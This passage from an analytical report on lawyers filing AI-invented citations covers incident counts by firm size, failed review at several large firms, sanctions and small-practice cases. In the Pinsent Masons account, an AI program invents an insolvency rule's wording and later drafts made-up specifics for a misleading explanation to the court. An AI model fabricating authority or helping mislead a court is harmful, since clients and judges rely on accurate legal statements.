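| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

Only seven incidents came from firms of more than 100 lawyers. K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, with more than 1,000 lawyers each, were the two largest.

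Pfefferkorn acknowledges that she sometimes had to guess that a lawyer was solo, typically because the lawyer had no website and the firm had a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith". Some of those offices may have had a second lawyer. If ten of the 65 counted as solo did, the solo share would fall from 50% to 43%. Other firm sizes came from third parties whose figures may have been out of date. She also left out entries that the database listed under expert witnesses, which excluded some high-profile matters such as *Concord v. Anthropic*. The table has only seven incidents at large firms, so two or three more would change that part noticeably.

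Five lawyers, all solo or in small firms, had 12 cases between them, and one family lawyer had four in 30 days. These repeat cases raise the solo and small-firm totals without adding any new lawyers.

Nobody seems to have published a later count by firm size. The database does not record firm size, as Vaquill points out, so updating the table would mean looking up several hundred firms by hand. The database now has about five times as many lawyer entries as when Pfefferkorn downloaded it, and the split by firm size could be different among the newer cases.

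### Incidents compared with numbers of lawyers

The simplest way to allow for the number of lawyers who practise alone is to divide each group's share of incidents by its share of lawyers. A result of 1 means the group appears as often as expected from its size, and a result of 2 means it appears twice as often.

Massachusetts and California have usable figures. NORC's *Massachusetts Lawyer Census* collected the practice sizes of 43,682 active lawyers in 2020 and 2021. The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* (2019) reports that 21% of the state's active lawyers were solo and 37% worked in law firms. Solo practitioners therefore made up 36% (21/58) of lawyers in private practice, a group that excludes government lawyers, among others. The table below applies both states' figures to Pfefferkorn's incidents, excluding the two government offices.

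| Lawyers in the firm | Share of 127 incidents | Share of lawyers, Massachusetts | Ratio | Share of private practice, California | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 51% | 27% | 1.9 | 36% | 1.4 |
| 2–100 | 43% | 52% | 0.8 | 44% | 1.0 |
| More than 100 | 5.5% | 21% | 0.3 | 20% | 0.3 |

On these figures, a solo practitioner is 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely to appear as the average lawyer. The upper figure is probably a little too high, because the Massachusetts census includes lawyers in organisations other than law firms. A solo practitioner is also more likely to appear than a lawyer in a firm of more than 100, by a factor of about five using the Californian figures and about seven using those from Massachusetts. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if the large firms would usually have 14 incidents instead of the seven counted, their ratio would still be only about 0.5.

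Most other sources give a solo share close to the Massachusetts one. In Illinois, 25.1% of private practitioners were solo in 2023 (Sherman, 2024), which gives a ratio of 2.0. In a national survey of volunteers by the NCBE, the body that develops American bar exams, 1,889 respondents were solo and 5,739 worked in private firms, so about 25% were solo. *Percentage of Solo Lawyers in Private Practice* cites the American Bar Foundation for a much higher national share, 46.9%, in 1995. At that share the ratio would be 1.1, leaving almost no excess, but the share has probably fallen since then. In Illinois it fell by more than two percentage points between 2020 and 2023 alone.

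A rough comparison with the Massachusetts figures suggests that incidents, relative to the number of lawyers, drop most between small and medium-sized firms. If having any colleague at all were what mattered, the biggest drop should come between one lawyer and two. In Massachusetts, 38% of lawyers worked in practices of 2 to 20 and 14% in practices of 21 to 100. Pfefferkorn's firms of 2 to 25 had 40% of the incidents, about 1.1 times the Massachusetts share of lawyers, and her firms of 26 to 100 had 3%, about 0.2 times the share. The ratio therefore falls by somewhat less than half between solo practices and small firms, and by almost four fifths between small and medium-sized firms.

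The bands do not match exactly, and medium-sized firms had only four incidents, so this is weak evidence. But it is consistent with the light supervision that Rule 5.1 allows in small firms of experienced lawyers. The protection may come from things a firm acquires as it grows, such as staff who check citations, but it could equally come from the kind of work larger firms do.

### From lawyers to filings

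Many lawyers in large firms spend their careers on mergers, loans and tax and never go to court, so they have no chance to file a false citation. Among those who litigate, several often work on the same brief. It would therefore be better to compare each group's share of the decisions with its share of briefs, or ideally of briefs drafted with AI, than with its share of lawyers. Good national figures for briefs of either kind are hard to find, so one can only work out how different the groups would have to be to explain the counts.

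Solo practitioners would have to write 51% of all lawyers' briefs for the solo excess to disappear. That means writing nearly three times as many briefs per head as other lawyers on the Massachusetts figures, or nearly twice as many on the Californian figures. The Californian ratio does not seem far-fetched.

The gap between solo practitioners and large firms is wider, but it also shrinks quickly when adjusted for the number of briefs each lawyer produces. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of solo practitioners litigate and each writes briefs alone, while 50% of large-firm lawyers litigate and three of them share each brief, solo practitioners would produce 3.6 times as many briefs per lawyer. Measured per brief, their excess over large-firm lawyers would fall from a factor of seven to about two on the Massachusetts figures, and from five to 1.4 on the Californian ones. An excess of that size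 would still matter to clients, but it is small enough that differences in detection could explain it.

This correction is complicated because the three lawyers who share a brief also read one another's work, so staffing and supervision partly overlap in a large firm. Counting per brief is still the right way to measure a client's risk.

Ordinary professional discipline shows a similar pattern. Solo practitioners were 60% of the lawyers sanctioned in Illinois in 2025, according to the state disciplinary commission's *2025 Annual Report Highlights*. That is 2.4 times their 25.1% share of private practice in 2023, slightly higher than the ratio of 2.0 for AI incidents on the same base. The Illinois total was only 63 sanctions, for misconduct of every kind, but the figures suggest that AI has not created a new weakness peculiar to solo practitioners. They were already disciplined more often,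 whether because they lack colleagues or because their clients are more likely than large companies to complain to a regulator.

### Who gets caught

Some lawyers' errors are more likely to be noticed than others'. In Pfefferkorn's cases, the lawyer responsible acted for the plaintiff in 64 and for the defendant in 35. The other 15, such as bankruptcies and family disputes, fit neither label. Small practices often represent individuals suing an insurer or an employer. The defendant's lawyers in these suits have the money and the motive to look up every case in the plaintiff's brief, so the plaintiff's lawyers may get caught more often for the same number of mistakes.

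Solo practitioners also do much work in which nobody is likely to catch their errors. When a lawyer in Connecticut cited invented cases against an unrepresented person, the judge remarked that no adversary was capable of alerting the court. The database also has relatively few entries from state courts, which hear the great majority of American cases, including most family and housing disputes. In June 2026, about 720 of its 1,058 American entries came from federal courts and about 340 from state courts, according to the UNC Law Library. Solo practitioners probably do much of the work in state courts, so the database may miss many of their errors. It is unclear whether uneven detection makes solo practitioners look worse or better overall.

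Large firms may also have low counts because they have more staff to find and correct errors. The count rightly excludes errors corrected before filing. But it also omits errors that a firm discovers after filing and reports to the court in a correction that no judge comments on, even though review failed in those cases.

However, a correction does not always keep a firm out of the database. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the insurer's lawyers corrected two citations a week after filing, but the judge still pursued the other errors in the document. The court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the mistakes without AI. Charlotin's entry records this outcome, so a case in the database did not necessarily involve AI.

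It seems unlikely that large firms appear rarely because their lawyers avoid AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms for the summer, said they used AI at work. The figure was 80% a year earlier, during the period that Pfefferkorn studied. If solo practitioners use AI less than lawyers in firms do, they are overrepresented per user by more than the ratios above. For example, if their rate of use were three quarters that of lawyers in firms, the ratios per user would be a third larger.

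The tools these lawyers use may matter more. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the tool, with ChatGPT appearing in 18 and Westlaw's AI tools in six. Vaquill's later count names a tool in 117 of 587 lawyer entries. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product made for lawyers. The numbers are too incomplete to compare the tools' reliability, or to rule out that lone lawyers make more errors partly because they rely on a general chatbot and cannot afford a full legal database in which to check its output. Steven Schwartz was in a similar position in *Mata*, although he worked in a firm. If tools are part of the cause, a cheaper research subscription might help such lawyers as much as a supervisor would. Pfefferkorn emphasises overwork and thin support in small offices, which would also lead to more errors.

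### Candour and the size of the penalty

An entry in the database can record anything from a mild warning to a suspension. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries for American lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 listed an amount above $1, with a median of $3,000. These amounts include opponents' legal costs as well as fines.

*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) examines what separates the mild outcomes from the harsh ones. Feldman reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. His closer analysis used only cases with a meaningful connection to AI, a final outcome and enough information to judge how the lawyer behaved after the error came to light.

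The consequences depended first on how serious the original error was, and nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed someone else, or repeated the misconduct or added inaccuracies after a warning, and markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted what had happened. Part of the difference may be that small mistakes are easier to admit, so the comparison does not prove that candour itself reduced the penalty. But judges sometimes say that candour would have reduced it. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

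A count of penalties by firm size would therefore measure how lawyers respond to being caught as well as how well they check their work. A firm can in principle respond better, because a partner who did not write the brief can insist on telling the court about the mistake. A solo practitioner has to make that decision while frightened and possibly embarrassed, with no colleague to consult. But colleagues can also stand by a mistake together, as they did in *Mata*.

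### Counts in the United Kingdom

The British figures are much smaller. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classed 64 of his 100 entries as people representing themselves, a category that includes lawyers acting for themselves and companies without a lawyer. Another 18 involved lawyers or law-firm teams, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures describe his collection and do not establish rates of error. Eighteen entries are also too few to divide by size of firm.

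The 42 reports that the SRA received in the year to July 2026 may include incidents that no court has written about. These reports are not findings, and several investigations were still open in August, according to the Law Gazette. The matters under investigation include poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality as well as inaccurate citations, so the 42 cannot be added to Lee's entries or compared directly with them.

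According to the SRA, some reports came from senior judges, and in several cases solicitors reported themselves. Self-reporting could skew any future breakdown by firm size toward large firms, the opposite direction from the American court cases. A large English firm has a compliance officer who may learn of a colleague's false citation and report it to the regulator, while in a sole practice the compliance officer is usually the same person who filed the citation.

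## Cases in which a law firm's own review missed false citations

Pinsent Masons, a large English firm, reported itself in 2026 after two of its experienced solicitors approved a letter to the High Court that quoted an insolvency rule invented by an AI tool. At least five sizeable American firms have filed false authorities since the start of 2025. The judgments in such cases often record who read a draft and what they looked at, which makes it possible to find where the review failed, but the cases can't show how often review inside firms works.

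### Pinsent Masons and the invented rule

An insolvency practitioner was changing firms and needed to hand over the companies he was managing, some as administrator and some as liquidator. Such transfers are routine, and judges usually approve them on paper, without a hearing or an opposing party. The draft order from the law firm Pinsent Masons also included the practitioner's "release", which would free him from liability for his past work. On 20 March 2026 the judge asked what power he had to release a liquidator, since the Insolvency Act did not seem to contain one.

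In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) reconstructs the firm's reply almost minute by minute, because the firm gave him 59 pages of exchanges between a junior solicitor, "Lawyer A", and an AI program it was piloting. The program first suggested rule 12.39, which is actually about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37 and got the answer that paragraph (5) expressly covered release. When Lawyer A asked for the exact wording, the program produced a convincing rule with two sub-paragraphs, along with a warning to check it on the government's legislation website. The real paragraph (5) only limits who may apply when an administrator is being replaced.

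Lawyer A emailed the wording to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once searched the Act for this power and found nothing. She knew courts had sometimes granted release anyway, so she assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed.

Shortly after noon on 30 March, Lawyer A sent round a draft of the reply, which the program had also written. Steven Cottee, a partner with more than 25 years' experience, took the quotation at face value and replied at 1.10pm that the draft looked "good to go". Poulton approved it an hour later after a cursory look, because Cottee had already checked it. Neither of them opened the rule or knew that AI had been used.

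Lawyer A kept questioning the program after both approvals. The program tried to retrieve the rule, failed, and again recommended checking the original. It also wrongly identified Lawyer A as the source of the quotation. Lawyer A then called the wording a paraphrase. In its last answer, at 2.42pm, the program strongly recommended spending a few minutes on the legislation website. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, left the invented text in italics after the words "which provides as follows", and sent the letter at 2.51pm. Neither supervisor heard about these exchanges or the edit.

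Mullen was surprised to learn of such a clear rule, looked it up and found that it did not exist. On 14 April the court asked the firm where the words came from. Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the program, which drafted a reply that admitted the error and apologised. Lawyer A had it remove the apology and add a reason for citing paragraph (5). Lawyer A had told Poulton that the wording was a summary, and Poulton asked for an explanation that it was a conclusion "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which supplied specifics for X, Y and Z. Poulton restored the apology and approved the letter without showing it to Cottee. In the letter, the firm told the court that it had never intended the words as a quotation.

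Mullen did not believe this and ordered the solicitors to explain themselves in witness statements. He accepted that Poulton and Cottee had not meant to mislead him but concluded that they had apparently failed to supervise Lawyer A adequately. He made no final findings about anyone and left the investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had referred itself. The firm and the two supervisors were publicly criticised, and the firm paid its former clients' extra costs, including the cost of new solicitors. Mullen wrote that he might have required only the payment of costs if the firm had given the true explanation and a proper apology in April.

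The firm's AI policy warned about fabrications and required a qualified person to check AI-assisted work "in the usual way". In practice, that check depended on solicitors reading a rule before quoting it. Three solicitors could have found the error by checking a free website, but each apparently left that to someone else.

### Butler Snow, where the reviewer added the false cases

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, concerns an error introduced during review. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prisons. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow filed two motions that contained five false citations between them.

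William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. Cranford checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not normally check citations his supervisors added. Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. Because Reeves had already reviewed the second, Lunsford looked mainly at its facts and headings and approved it within about 15 minutes.

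Butler Snow had warned its lawyers in June 2023 that language models could produce convincing but false research. Lawyers needed a practice group leader's written permission to use one, and had to check the results by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about this policy and broke it. The firm had been much less clear about who should check a senior lawyer's additions. Its general counsel told the judge that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify anything they sign, even if it comes from someone senior.

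Johnson's lawyers found the false citations about a week after the first motion. Judge Anna Manasco wrote that modest fines were plainly not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded Cranford, Reeves and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She did not sanction the firm or two colleagues who were named on the filings but had not worked on them.

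Rule 11 would ordinarily have made the firm share responsibility, but it did not apply because both motions concerned discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other before trial. Rule 11(d) has excluded discovery motions since 1993 because its drafters expected the discovery rules, particularly Rules 26 and 37, to provide their own penalties. Manasco found that those rules gave her no basis for punishing false statements of law. She was also unsure whether Alabama's ethics rule on candour, which prohibits only "knowing" falsehoods, covered lawyers who had simply not checked. She therefore relied on the court's inherent authority over the people who appear before it. Punishing someone under that authority requires bad faith or something equivalent.

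The 1993 revision that made firms answerable for their lawyers' filings exempted the kind of motion that Butler Snow filed. This exemption mattered more to the firm than to its lawyers. Judge Manasco found that the three lawyers' complete failure to verify was tantamount to bad faith, but she assessed Butler Snow on its own conduct and decided that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct.

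### Four more American firms

At Morgan & Morgan, only the author of a court filing read the draft. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025) describes how Rudwin Ayala wrote the filing, which concerned what evidence the jury should hear, and uploaded it to the firm's own AI platform, asking it to add case law. Eight of the nine cases in the final version did not exist. The filing also carried the electronic signatures of Ayala's supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and a local lawyer, Taly Goody, although neither had apparently received a copy. The judge held that they could not delegate the duty to check before signing. A reader might have become suspicious without looking up the cases, because the false citations had no page references for specific passages and gave only a year where lawyers normally give a full date.

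According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judge fined Ayala $3,000, revoked his permission to appear in the case and fined the other two $1,000 each. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let Morgan appear in a different case, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from the Wyoming case.

Gordon Rees has more than 1,600 lawyers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K*, but one of them, Cassie Preston, worked on a hospital's bankruptcy case much as a solo practitioner would. *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, explains that she represented one of the hospital's suppliers at the request of a close friend. She had little bankruptcy experience and did not consult the firm's bankruptcy group.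 After losing two motions, she filed a request for reconsideration that contained invented cases and quotations.

When opponents pointed out the false citations, Preston filed two more documents with further errors, less than 90 minutes before the hearing. At the hearing she denied that anyone had used AI and attributed the first draft to a younger lawyer. She later admitted that the denial was false. Her firm, Gordon Rees, had adopted an AI policy in June 2023 but had no record that Preston had acknowledged it.

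Goldberg Segalla had the most reviewers and the worst outcome for a client. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), the firm was trying to overturn a $24 million verdict for two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint. Danielle Malaty, a partner, researched part of the motion with ChatGPT and expected three other partners to review her work. One of them, Larry Mason, had led the trial and signed the motion. He read it for typos and factual accuracy, and told the judge that nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases.

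One of those cases was *Mack v. Anderson*, an invented ruling that supported Mason on a question he had repeatedly lost during the trial. No lawyer at the firm discussed it before the opponents reported that it did not exist. Judge Thomas Cushing accepted that Mason might not read every case, but thought a reasonable inquiry would at least include reading a newly discovered, favourable one on the central dispute. Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000. He also struck out two sections of the motion, including the argument that the damages were excessive, so the client lost part of its challenge to the verdict.

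In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite New York firm, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge for a filing full of AI errors, including invented citations. Calvert does not describe how the firm had reviewed the filing. The case shows that expensive firms make this mistake too, but it explains little about why their reviewers miss it.

The table compares the five firms whose review a judge described.

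| Firm | AI policy | Who read the draft | What they checked | Who found the errors | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsent Masons | Users responsible for output; supervisors to check AI-assisted work as usual | A partner and a senior associate | Neither looked up the rule | The judge | The firm, for its former clients' extra costs |
| Butler Snow | Written permission and full checks | The original drafter; for one motion, also the practice group leader | Grammar, typing errors, facts and headings | Opponents | The firm, for the investigation and related costs; no fines |
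| Morgan & Morgan | In-house AI tool; new safeguards only after the error | Only the author | No check of the cases | Opponents | The three signers, $5,000 in fines; opponents also recovered their fees |
| Gordon Rees | Prior approval; users to verify output | Apparently no second reader | The author skipped her usual citation check | Opponents and the judge | The firm, $55,721.20 |
| Goldberg Segalla | Approval required until 12 March 2025, then "meticulous" review of output | Several partners were responsible for review | The signer checked typing errors and trial facts | Opponents | The firm, $49,500; the signer, $10,000 |

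No second reader in these cases looked up the false citations, because each person assumed that somebody else had done so or would. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence that a firm can have several reviewers without assigning any of them to check citations, though they do little to show that colleagues cannot catch AI errors.

Policies aimed at AI did not fix that, partly because supervisors often did not know that anyone had used it. At Goldberg Segalla, Mason said one reason he suspected nothing was the firm's policy, which he described as a ban, but the firm had started allowing AI five days before he filed the motion on 17 March 2025. A rule requiring someone to look up every citation, whatever its source, would have worked even when a colleague hid their use of AI.

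### What the firms added afterwards

Several of these firms missed an early chance to limit the damage. Walmart's lawyers questioned Morgan & Morgan's cases on 29 January 2025, but Ayala did not realise anything was wrong until the judge intervened eight days later. Preston answered her opponents with more false authorities. Pinsent Masons' first explanation came from the same two solicitors and AI program that had produced the error. Nobody uninvolved took over, and the supervising partner apparently did not know that the judge had replied.

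Once senior management became involved, some firms responded on a scale that a solo practitioner would struggle to match. Butler Snow's lawyers examined every citation in 40 Alabama federal cases involving the five lawyers named on the motions. The firm also hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the work. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama gave this result as a reason not to suspend the three lawyers from practising there. Other clients also learned that their cases were probably unaffected.

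Gordon Rees's technology department listed about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared since joining the firm. A partner checked the court filings that contained legal citations and found a Georgia case in which Preston had also cited something invented. The office's managing partner took over that case, and the firm assigned a partner to each matter that Preston had been handling alone. The firm repaid the opponents' legal fees in full without disputing the amount.

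At Pinsent Masons, the compliance officer retrieved the AI program's records and gave them to the court. Without them, Mullen might never have learned that the program had repeatedly recommended checking the rule. The firm also reported itself to the SRA, although it initially left out Lawyer A's name. Lawyer A later contacted the regulator directly.

Goldberg Segalla's investigation was much less useful. In June 2025 the firm told the court that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the false *Mack* citation to one lawyer. In July, Mason told the judge three times that only one case was involved. The opponents' lawyer then found 14 places in the same motion where the cited cases did not support what the firm had written. He also found false authorities in two earlier filings, including a second nonexistent case. The firm had interviewed Malaty before dismissing her, but it had not told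 the court that she had used ChatGPT for those earlier filings.

The Circuit Court of Cook County treated what happened after the false citations were discovered as the most serious misconduct. The firm had 58 days between the opponents' first warning and the July hearing, about one day for each case in the motion. It attributed only the two non-existent cases to AI and never explained the other false quotations and holdings. Some of those may have come from ordinary bad research, which the partners' review also missed.

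The new procedures at Butler Snow and Gordon Rees go further than their old AI policies. Butler Snow promised to check before filing that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. Since September 2025 Gordon Rees has required its lawyers to check entire pleadings, or to confirm that a colleague on the case has done so. The old policies were weak because lawyers did not always follow them when busy, and the judgments cannot show whether the new procedures have the same problem.

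### When the firm is sanctioned too

Whether a judge sanctions the firm depends partly on which rule applies, as Butler Snow's release shows. But Gordon Rees was not sanctioned even though Rule 9011, the bankruptcy version of Rule 11, did apply and contains the same sentence on joint responsibility. Although the firm accepted responsibility for Preston's conduct, Judge Christopher Hawkins found sanctions inappropriate because the firm had taken reasonable steps before and after the error.

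Hawkins had some latitude to do this because he was acting on his own initiative. The opponents had settled their requests for sanctions once the firm paid their fees. In the federal circuit that includes Alabama, a judge who raises a Rule 11 violation without a request from the other side must find conduct "akin to contempt". Such conduct is easier to find in a lawyer who repeatedly files invented cases than in a firm that told her not to.

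Other judges have held firms responsible more readily. *Bankruptcy Judge Imposes $5,500 Sanction For Fake AI Cites* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a bankruptcy judge in Illinois made a lawyer and his firm jointly liable for $5,500 over an AI-assisted filing. In Wyoming, by contrast, the judge ordered the three lawyers who signed the filing to explain the false cases and, according to Thomson's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief*, did not sanction Morgan & Morgan. Two federal courts can therefore treat firms quite differently under almost identically worded rules.

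Illinois Rule 137, which applied in *Jordan*, covers the person who signs a filing, and state appeals courts disagree about whether a judge can also sanction the signer's firm. Cushing did not have to decide this because Goldberg Segalla accepted responsibility and asked him to impose any monetary sanction on the firm alone. Malaty paid nothing in this case because she had not signed the filing. She had also lost her job and now practises on her own. The total of $59,500 came from the 59.5 hours the opponents' lawyer spent exposing the errors, at $1,000 an hour.

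Mullen did not fine Pinsent Masons. However, the High Court had warned in *Ayinde* (2025), an earlier English case on false citations, that judges would ask whether law firm leaders had taken practical measures against the misuse of AI. In *Cork v Smith*, that question is now largely for the SRA, which can examine Lawyer A's training as well as the two letters.

### Whether leniency weakens the reason to check

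Butler Snow and Gordon Rees avoided sanctions partly because of policies that had failed to prevent the errors. Other firms could conclude that they need a policy more than someone to look up citations, especially since writing a policy once takes little work compared with checking every brief.

Fines alone would have to be very large to give a firm enough reason to check its citations. If checking a case takes ten minutes and a lawyer's time costs the firm $300 an hour, checking the 58 cases in Goldberg Segalla's motion would cost $2,900. If one unchecked brief in 1,000 led to a penalty, a firm that cared only about penalties would check every brief only if each penalty exceeded $2.9 million. Even a one-minute check that each case exists would require penalties above $290,000. These figures are invented, apart from the number of cases, and clients often pay for checking by the hour. But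 sanctions of around $50,000 are probably too small to be a large firm's main reason to check, whether or not judges spare firms with good policies.

A firm that escapes sanctions can still face other consequences. The judge did not sanction Gordon Rees, but the firm paid over $6,000 more than Goldberg Segalla, which the judge did sanction. Butler Snow had to pay for the Morgan Lewis review and lost three lawyers from the case. There is also a good argument for some leniency, because a firm that expects credit for a thorough investigation has a reason to look for further errors and disclose them. Goldberg Segalla's narrow account shows how much harm a firm can do by minimising the problem instead.

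The prospect of losing clients should deter lawyers more than a fine, but it doesn't do so reliably. A representative of Alabama's attorney general told Manasco that Lunsford remained the office's "counsel of choice" even after the false citations came to light. Manasco gave this as a reason why reprimands and modest fines have little effect. Disqualification at least removed the three lawyers from that case, and a personal penalty gives each signer a reason to check citations regardless of how the court treats the firm. But the firm decides how much time its lawyers have for checking, and a signer with too many cases may risk not checking.

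In the two Alabama decisions, the judges accepted too little as reasonable prevention. They gave the firms credit for warning their lawyers without requiring evidence that anyone had checked whether the lawyers complied. Hawkins noticed that Gordon Rees could not show that Preston had acknowledged its policies. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that he directed the firm to send his opinion and its current policies to every lawyer and collect acknowledgements. But Reeves knew Butler Snow's policy and broke it anyway, so an acknowledgement is weak evidence of compliance. A judge could instead give credit only to firms that had regularly checked the citations in a sample of their filings before anything went wrong.

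## Cases of lawyers working alone or in very small firms

In a very small firm, the owner may be the only person who could notice that nobody is following the AI policy. A solo practitioner has no such check. Courts have therefore had to decide what an owner should have done about a junior's false citation, and what to order when a lawyer with no supervisor writes one.

### The owner in Hill v. Workday

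Webb Law Group, a small Californian firm, represented Anthony Hill in a lawsuit against his former employer, the software company Workday. On 21 July 2025 the firm filed its part of a joint letter to the court about a dispute over evidence. It cited one case that did not exist and misdescribed another. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Katherine Cervantes, a relatively junior lawyer, had prepared the filing with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI research tool. The firm had recently bought access to the tool and was using it for the first time. Cervantes asked a paralegal to check the citations, but the paralegal missed the false one and Cervantes never looked it up herself.

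Judge Peter Kang questioned the citation on 30 July, and Cervantes replied the same day. She first implied that Westlaw's copying tool had failed, and later that the error had occurred during pasting. Kang found the first explanation highly improbable because the parts of the citation did not match one another, and Cervantes could not explain how pasting could have caused the error. He decided he did not need to find the exact cause, since anyone who had looked for the case would have caught the error. He ordered Cervantes to take four hours of training and circulate his order in the office.

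Lenden Webb, the firm's owner, whose name was also on the letter, took much longer to respond. He missed a hearing in August because he was questioning a witness in another case, and he believed the judge wanted to hear only from the people who had written the letter. In September Kang ordered him to explain how he had supervised Cervantes, and again got no answer. By then Hill was representing himself and the firm had stopped monitoring the case. Webb finally responded on 23 October, the day after court staff emailed him a further order. Kang accepted this explanation for the delay.

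Webb admitted that he had not read the letter or supervised Cervantes's use of the tool. He had trained her and worked with her for seven years, and he trusted her much as LoDuca had trusted Schwartz in *Mata*. He told Kang that the firm had held training on the misuse of AI before it started using CoCounsel, a professional research tool. He had read the publisher's disclaimer about accuracy, but a sales representative had assured him that there was "no way" the tool could invent cases. Nobody at the firm opened the case, despite the training and having a paralegal to check citations.

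In *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the lawyer, Webb, on 28 April to pay $1,001 personally. Judge Kang prohibited the firm from paying it, although this matters less when the lawyer owns the firm. Webb also had to take four hours of training, at least half of it on supervising junior lawyers and staff, and send the court's orders and his own responses to all the firm's lawyers and paralegals.

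As in the Butler Snow case, Rule 11 did not apply, because the letter concerned discovery. Kang instead used the court's inherent authority and its local rules, which require lawyers to follow California's ethics rules, including Rule 5.1 on supervision. He thought a supervising lawyer should at least read every pleading and check its citations, a much stricter standard than the one in the ABA's comments on Rule 5.1. If other judges adopt his reading, the owner of a small firm would have to do this for every pleading the juniors write, and an owner with several busy juniors might have to take on less work.

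Kang found Webb's remedies conceptually similar to those of McGuireWoods, a large national firm that had faced a comparable order in Georgia. A small firm can afford training. But Kang had "some lingering concern" because Webb had not described a specific procedure for checking the citations in filings under his own name.

### Three factors from Oklahoma

Kang drew on a framework from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025). Judge Jason Robertson wrote it for cases in which a false citation has come to light and the court has held a hearing. He considers three factors:

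- **Verification and inquiry:** whether a person checked every authority in a recognised primary source before filing.
- **Candour and correction:** whether the lawyers promptly disclosed their use of AI and corrected the errors.
- **Accountability and supervision:** whether supervising or associated lawyers exercised oversight, and whether the firm had safeguards.

Under the last factor, Robertson counts the lack of an AI policy against a firm, so the firm cannot use it as a defense.

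Harrison Howie signed 11 filings for Suzanna and Roger Mattox that contained 28 false or misleading citations, including 14 to cases that did not exist. Howie had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive, and it changed his citations. When the opponents reported that they could not find several cases, he asked to amend the filings to correct "clerical and formatting errors". Robertson then reviewed every document the Mattoxes' lawyers had filed.

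Three other lawyers were officially on the case, but Howie was working much like a solo practitioner. Ryan Scott relied on the filings in hearings without questioning them. Sach Oliver's firm had referred the case to Howie, but it had no AI policy for referred cases and apparently reviewed none of the filings. Gary Buckles was local counsel, a lawyer based in the district who sponsors colleagues from elsewhere. He had joined "as a favor" and never met the clients or read the filings.

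Robertson fined Howie $3,000, Scott $2,000 and Oliver $1,000. He had considered $10,000 to $15,000 for Howie but reduced the amount after hearing all four lawyers accept responsibility. The Howie and Oliver firms also had to split the defendants' $23,495.90 in fees and expenses, which was more than the fines. Buckles paid nothing but may not act as local counsel for visiting lawyers in the district for a year. That penalty seems well chosen, because local counsel who read the filings could provide a useful check on an outside lawyer who has no colleagues.

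The framework fits less well when a lawyer works entirely alone. A judge can credit or blame a firm for its supervision, but a solo practitioner has no supervisor to assess. The main safeguard such a practice can offer is the lawyer's own checking, which the first factor already covers. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the lawyer checked the work before filing it and was honest afterwards.

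### A brother's draft in the Upper Tribunal

The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) deals with two British immigration cases. In one, Fiza Munir challenged a refusal to let her stay in the country after her studies. Her solicitors, City Law Practice, filed 20 pages of legal argument, and Judge Blundell could not find four of the authorities as cited. One resembled a decision he had written, but the filing attributed it to the wrong court and gave it a conclusion he had not reached.

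Blundell ordered the firm's compliance officer, Zubair Rasheed, to identify who had written the argument. Rasheed was also the supervising solicitor and the person named on the claim form. He replied that Waheed Malik, a "part-time trainee lawyer", had written it under his supervision. At the hearing, Rasheed described Malik as a "very junior caseworker" and eventually revealed that Malik was his brother.

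Rasheed blamed his failure to check the draft on his mother's illness, but the medical evidence concerned August and he had filed the claim in June. He also believed that his staff had no way of using AI at work, but the judges pointed out that anyone with Google has access to it. Rasheed was unsure whether his brother had worked on two, three or four other cases, and the spreadsheet he offered as a record had no entry even for Munir's case. City Law Practice may therefore have cited invented authorities in other clients' cases without anyone being able to tell those clients. Gordon Rees, by contrast, had been able to trace its lawyer's other work.

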